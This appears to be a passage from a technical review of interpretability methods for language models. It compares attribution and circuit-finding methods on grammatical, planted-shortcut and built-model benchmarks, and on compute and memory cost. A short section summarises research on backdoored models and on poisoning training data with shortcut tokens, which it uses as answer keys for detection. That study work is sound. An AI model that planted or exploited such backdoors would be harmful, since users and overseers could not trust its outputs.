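The test used about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences for GPT-2 and Llama, and slightly fewer for BERT. Each sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" in the example. A parser identified the subject. The methods explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. Only sentences where the model chose the right form counted, which was 92% to 97% of them, depending on the model.

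Suppose a method scores the five words of "The keys to the cabinet" as 0.5, 2, −1, 0.5 and 3. Arras and colleagues' four metrics would give:

| Metric | What it measures | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two accuracy | whether the subject is among the two highest scores | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the subject's rank | 0.50 |
| Relevance mass | the subject's share of all positive scores | 0.33 |
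| Sign accuracy | the share of words with the expected sign: positive for the subject, zero or negative for the rest | 0.40 |

The next table gives top-two accuracy. BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked, while the other models receive only the words before the verb. BERT's inputs are therefore longer, which makes the subject harder to find by chance.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
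|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient (size only) | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Input times gradient | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

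All three decomposition methods do far better than the gradient methods on GPT-2 and Llama. ALTI-Logit is the best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP is the best on Llama, each by a wide margin. The same two methods lead on reciprocal rank, but on relevance mass LRP slightly beats ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models (0.367 against 0.342 on the small one).

Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal. Part of it may come from the marker that opens every Llama input, which GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add by default. In their example sentences for Llama, ALTI-Logit gives both the marker and the subject high scores, which can lower the subject's rank. The marker wouldn't explain why LRP also falls behind AttnLRP on Llama.

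The results don't settle whether to freeze the attention weights. Freezing them worked better on GPT-2 here, but RelP with frozen attention weights did no better than random on GPT-2 small when Arora and colleagues scored components on IOI.

On sign accuracy, random scores get 0.50 and every decomposition method does worse, including AttnLRP on the Llama models, where it finds the subject well. Arras and colleagues conclude that the metric rests on the mistaken assumption that words other than the subject must have zero or negative scores. The plain gradient does worst, with 0.04 on BERT. Its scores measure only size and are always positive, so it necessarily gets nearly every word outside the subject wrong.

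The comparison leaves out IG and perturbation methods, partly because they require choices, such as a baseline, that a user can't tune without knowing the correct attributions. It is therefore good evidence about decomposition methods but can't be used to rank them against occlusion or IG.

Errors in an answer key can matter as much as the choice of method. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), which introduced ALTI-Logit, included a similar test. Arras and colleagues found that its answer key marked the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to a later subject. ALTI-Logit's reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with the original key and 0.81 with the corrected one.

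### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted the answer in the training data. They took three text classification datasets and added 20% more examples, each containing invented tokens that determined its label. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In the second, these tokens determined the label only if a third token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

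They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On a test set where only the shortcut gave the label, models trained with the extra examples got at least 99.7% right, while models trained without them got 50%. Sarpong and Commey value this protocol because it provides evidence of what the model relies on, which human labels can't provide.

The table shows the range of precision over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Precision is the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method puts at the top of its ranking. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time.

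| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (size only) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| IG, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The simplest method did best on BERT, but averaging the entries of the gradient instead of measuring its size cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. With a baseline of zeros, IG did exactly as badly on BERT as input times gradient. This is probably because BERT normalises its embeddings immediately, so shrinking them towards zero changes almost nothing and every step along the path gives the same ranking.

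Bastings and colleagues recommended gradient size for finding simple shortcuts in BERT, but warned that results may not carry over to other models. The agreement test supports their warning, since gradient size tied with AttnLRP on BERT base but was barely better than random on Llama.

An invented token that always determines the label is an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead used actors' names in film reviews and measured how strongly GPT-2 relied on them. They put one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones, changing about 0.3% of the training set. Inserting the name associated with the opposite label into test reviews lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the model misclassified every test review with the misleading name.

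Eshuijs and colleagues compared the scores that each method gave to the planted name and to a neutral name in the same review. LIME and their own method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), separated the two better than IG did. HTA finds the attention heads that push most strongly towards a label and traces their output back to the positions they attend to. LIME matched HTA on AUROC, but HTA left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. HTA had an advantage in this test because the team designed it after studying how the same models process the names.

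Work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour, provides more recent answer keys:

- *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a backdoor involving French output. A gradient method gave high scores to some features in late layers that help the model produce French, even though changing those features didn't control the backdoor.
- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores each token in the vocabulary by how much fine-tuning changed a layer's response to it. The raw scores were misleading, since those from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Comparing each token's score with its scores in several clean models corrects for what they share.

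*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the same approach for training examples by teaching models invented facts, so only the documents containing a fact can be its source.

### Whether built models resemble ordinary ones

InterpBench models are tiny, and each performs a single task. But Gupta and colleagues report that the models' weights are distributed much like those of normally trained models, and that ablating the components ACDC rejects affects both kinds of model similarly. They also describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple model won't give faithful results in a large one.

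That argument fails because built models aren't easier in every respect. Their tiny gradients handicap plain EAP, which did nearly as well as the best methods on CMD in ordinary models. Exact edge patching scores below chance on MIB's built model but has the lowest CMD for IOI on GPT-2 small. A failure on a built model is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but not enough to reject it.

In another respect, built models are probably too easy a test, because their training discourages self-repair. Step 2 of the training requires a swap inside the circuit to change the output just as it would in the program, so the output would be wrong if other components compensated for the swap. A method could therefore do well on InterpBench and still miss the backup heads in GPT-2.

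The "known" circuit also depends on the type of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, components outside the circuit affected the output. Training stops these components from responding to changes in the input, but they can still contribute a constant amount, which zero ablation removes. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

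As Tan and colleagues point out, there is no established way to prove which circuit an ordinary model uses, so models built with a known circuit remain the only direct check on edge scores.

### Whether the model uses the marked word

A different weakness of a grammatical answer key is that the model may rely on words the key doesn't list. In "These keys to the cabinet", "These" is enough to show that the verb should be plural. If the model relies on it, a faithful method will rank "These" first and get a lower score.

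The models were not simply matching the verb to the nearest noun, since the nouns between subject and verb would often have led them to the wrong answer, and they were rarely wrong. But two-thirds of the sentences need a plural verb, so a model with a general preference for plurals could get some of them right without using the subject. A direct check would be to change "keys" to "key", adjust any words that must agree with it, and keep the sentence only if the model's preference switches to the singular verb. That would confirm that the grammatical number of the subject phrase matters, but not which of its words the model uses.

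The same doubt applies to *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which uses a curated dataset with distracting text. Gradient and attention methods got negative alignment scores on it, while HETA, the method the paper introduces, did better. But if a distraction influenced the model, a method that highlighted it would be faithful and still score lower.

Planted shortcuts are less open to this objection because the tester can measure their effect, but they don't guarantee that the planted token matters most in every text. A review full of praise may push the model towards "positive" as strongly as the token does. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated their test with shortcuts that contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. Eshuijs and colleagues used names as weaker shortcuts. The average effect of these names is known, but a name doesn't change the prediction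 in every review, so a low score for it may be correct where it made little difference.

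## Running time and memory

An attribution method's running time depends mainly on how many times it runs the model. A backward pass that computes gradients for activations but not for weights takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the table adds the two counts together.

The example is one 200-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads and about 1.6 million edges by MIB's counting method.

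| Method | Passes grow with | Passes in the example | Needs a counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | tokens | 201 | no |
| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | tokens × orders | about 20,000 | no |
| Activation patching, heads | heads | 1,026 | yes |
| Activation patching, edges | edges | about 1.6 million | yes |
| Attribution patching, EAP, RelP | – | 3 | yes |
| EAP-IG-inputs, 5 steps | steps | about 12 | yes |
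| EAP-IG-activations, 5 steps | steps × layers | about 320 | yes |
| DePass, tokens | tokens | the work of about 200 | no |
| AttnLRP, LTP | – | 2 | no |
| MAttr, heads and MLP blocks | training steps | about 1,500 for the whole task | yes |
| MAttr, edges | training steps | about 15,000 for the whole task | yes |

The number of edges is the main obstacle to exact patching, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 7 times as many heads as GPT-2 small and 49 times as many edges. Mueller and colleagues left out methods that would take more than a week to run, so MIB has exact edge patching results only for its two smallest models.

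An efficient program can run faster than these counts suggest. Patching a head in layer 20 doesn't change the activations in earlier layers, so the program can reuse them. It can also process many altered prompts in one batch. But the work still grows with the number of components.

### Why DePass takes as long as patching

DePass uses a single "decomposed" forward pass, in which every layer processes a separate vector for each source. With 200 sources, this takes about as much arithmetic as running the model 200 times. The only work DePass avoids is recomputing the attention weights.

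The vectors also take up memory. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 14,000 MLP neurons. Storing a vector of 4,096 numbers for each neuron at each of 200 positions would take about 23 GB at 16 bits per number, on top of 16 GB for the model. The program therefore has to process the sources in batches. Jantsch and colleagues write the number of passes as $\lceil M/B \rceil$ for $M$ sources in batches of $B$, but each pass does $B$ times the work of a pass for one source.

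LTP and other backward methods avoid this growth, but they need a new backward pass for every output they explain separately. To measure how each of 20 prompt tokens affected each token of a 300-token answer, a backward method needs 300 backward passes. Occlusion needs 21 forward passes, because each pass covers the whole answer, and DePass needs a similar amount of computation.

### Measured times for LTP

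Jantsch and colleagues timed LTP against activation patching and DePass on A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory. The table gives seconds.

| Model | Known 1000: patching | DePass | LTP | SQuAD v2.0: patching | DePass | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.88 | 14.91 | 4.98 | 5,371 | 5,452 | 129 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 17.58 | 15.74 | 5.33 | 7,229 | 6,987 | 142 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 10.32 | 9.04 | 4.00 | 7,337 | 4,905 | 119 |
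| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.33 | 16.87 | 5.55 | 9,604 | 10,809 | 171 |

LTP is two to three times as fast as the other two methods on Known 1000 and 41 to 63 times as fast on SQuAD. The timings come from a single run over an unstated number of prompts, so these ratios are more useful than the times in seconds.

That pattern suggests the timed task was scoring tokens. For a ten-token prompt, patching needs about 11 passes and LTP needs two, and the gap widens as the text gets longer. Patching all 1,024 heads would have taken several hundred times as long as LTP on both datasets. If this is right, the timings understate how much time LTP saves when scoring components.

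The comparison includes no gradient method, so it doesn't show that LTP is faster than its closest competitors. AttnLRP, like LTP, uses one forward and one backward pass, so it should take about as long.

LTP's running time, which Jantsch and colleagues describe as constant, is constant only with respect to the number of components. Each pass takes longer on a longer prompt because attention compares every pair of tokens.

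### Two procedures called IG

"Integrated Gradients" for components can mean moving all of them together from their counterfactual values to their original ones, or moving one head at a time while the rest of the model stays at its original values. With ten steps, the first method takes ten forward and ten backward passes per prompt, regardless of the number of heads. The second takes ten of each per head, which is 10,240 backward passes per prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

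The two procedures also measure different things. For example, if the output is $x_1 x_2$ and both heads have the value 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, moving them together gives each a score of 0.5. Moving them one at a time gives each a score of 1, as activation patching would.

Activation patching finds a head's exact effect with one forward pass, while one-head-at-a-time IG takes about 20 times as many passes to approximate it. IG run this way is useful for studying where the approximation errors come from, but there is no practical reason to run it on a large model. The 25 GPU-days are therefore a poor guide to how much compute accurate scores require. Zhang and Wang must have patched every head of the 8B model, since they needed the true effects to measure each method's errors.

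### What the second-order correction costs

The one-step correction adds a second backward pass to attribution patching. On three models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, it took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching alone. On the 8B and 9B models, it took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task.

Those running times seem too long for the method Zhang and Wang describe, in which two backward passes per prompt cover all the components at once. Their tasks have at most 200 prompts, so even 2.4 hours is at least 43 seconds per prompt, far longer than one forward and two backward passes through an 8B model should take. Perhaps the program handled the heads separately, in which case exact patching would have been both faster and more accurate.

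Handling all the components at once has a different problem. The quantity it computes for component $i$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change in component $j$ and $H_{ij}$ is the block of second derivatives that links $i$ and $j$. The correction for patching $i$ alone should include only the $j = i$ term. In the example with $x_1 x_2$, the gradient already gives the right fall of 1 for each head. The batched correction changes both to 0.5, the same answer as moving the heads together.

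In Zhang and Wang's test on IOI with GPT-2 small, correcting only the components with a high reliability score gave 97% of the gain from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. However, computing that score already requires the second-order term, so one might as well apply the one-step correction to every component. Selection can save time with the five-step version, where the first step determines which components get the other four. The gain was smaller with a stricter threshold on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, where selective correction lowered the median error by 24% and 30%, compared with about 90% for correcting every component.

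For edges, scoring takes so little time that these differences hardly matter. On one L40S GPU with 100 prompts and GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang measured these times:

- EAP took 1.6 seconds.
- EAP-IG-inputs took 4.9 seconds.
- The one-step correction took 5.8 seconds.
- The five-step correction took 4.5 seconds.

Five steps can't involve less work than one, so something other than the passes, such as start-up time, must account for part of these figures. Running MIB's test on the resulting circuits takes another 12 to 24 minutes, whichever method produced the scores.

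### Memory

A forward pass can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A backward pass uses them again, so the program must store them all or recompute them.

Jantsch and colleagues call LTP's peak memory comparable to the other methods'. On SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LTP peaked at 17,512 MB, activation patching at 15,649 MB and DePass at 17,211 MB. But the model's weights account for about 15,300 MB of each figure, assuming 16-bit storage. Beyond the weights, LTP used roughly 2,200 MB and activation patching about 330 MB.

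All three methods used more memory on the short prompts of Known 1000 than on SQuAD, for every model. The batches may have been larger on Known 1000, in which case the memory figures for the two datasets aren't comparable.

Long inputs are a bigger problem, because LTP stores the attention weights, and their number grows with the square of the prompt's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weights for a 1,000-token prompt take about 2 GB. At 10,000 tokens they take about 200 GB, more than any single GPU in these experiments can hold. Recomputing each layer's attention weights during the backward pass would avoid storing them all, but would add roughly the computation of one forward pass. Activation patching and occlusion don't have this problem because they need no backward pass.

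Learning a mask over edges can take even more memory. All the heads in a layer normally read the same vector. With edge masks, each head needs a separate mix of earlier outputs for its query, key and value, so Llama-3.1-8B has 3,072 separate attention inputs at each position instead of 32. This is probably why Mueller and colleagues couldn't fit uniform gradient sampling (UGS) on an 80 GB GPU for the larger models, even with one prompt at a time. Arora and colleagues did train MAttr on the edges of all four MIB models, so the limit doesn't apply to every mask-learning method.

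The scores take little memory. The Adam optimiser also stores two running averages for each score, which is trivial for about 1,000 heads and MLP blocks but adds up when scoring individual model parameters. Plain gradient descent doesn't store these averages and does about as well on heads and blocks, though it needs a different learning rate.

### Paying once for a whole task

MAttr trains for 500 steps to rank heads and MLP blocks. Each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so the whole run takes about as many passes as attribution patching on 500 prompts. Exact patching of the 1,057 components of Llama-3.1-8B (its heads, MLP blocks and input) would reach that number during its second prompt. For edges, MAttr trains for 5,000 steps, which take about 1% of the passes that exact patching needs for a single prompt.

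Training isn't always the expensive option even against gradient methods, because circuit researchers average those scores over many prompts as well. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, IG with ten steps ran on 100 to 1,000 prompts per task, which took 1,000 to 10,000 backward passes against MAttr's 500. Other mask-learning methods needed more:

- Node Pruning and a simpler masking method each trained for 3,000 steps on heads and blocks.
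- Repeating that training at many circuit sizes, to get a ranking like MAttr's, took about 50 times as much compute as MAttr.
- UGS used between 7,200 and 114,000 prompts to score edges.

These counts exclude tuning. Each learning rate tried requires another training run, although Arora and colleagues found that a wide range of rates worked for heads and blocks.

MAttr produces one ranking for the task. Applying it to another thousand prompts of the same kind takes no further compute, but the ranking is the same for all of them, so it can't explain why the model got a particular prompt wrong. Explaining a single prompt takes three passes with attribution patching and two with LTP, while training a new mask on that prompt would take hundreds of times as many. Arora and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict scores for each input, which would spread the training compute over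 many inputs while still allowing their scores to differ.

### Working without a counterfactual prompt

LTP, AttnLRP and DePass split up an output that the model has already computed, so they need only the original prompt. Patching methods usually also need a matched counterfactual prompt.

The extra forward pass takes little compute, but writing the matched prompts can be much harder. For IOI and MCQA, Mueller and colleagues could generate them from templates that vary content such as names or an object's colour. The ARC science questions have no common template, so their counterfactuals change only the order of the answers or the symbols that label them. A researcher who wants to know which fact in such a question mattered would have to write new pairs by hand or use a method that needs only the original question.
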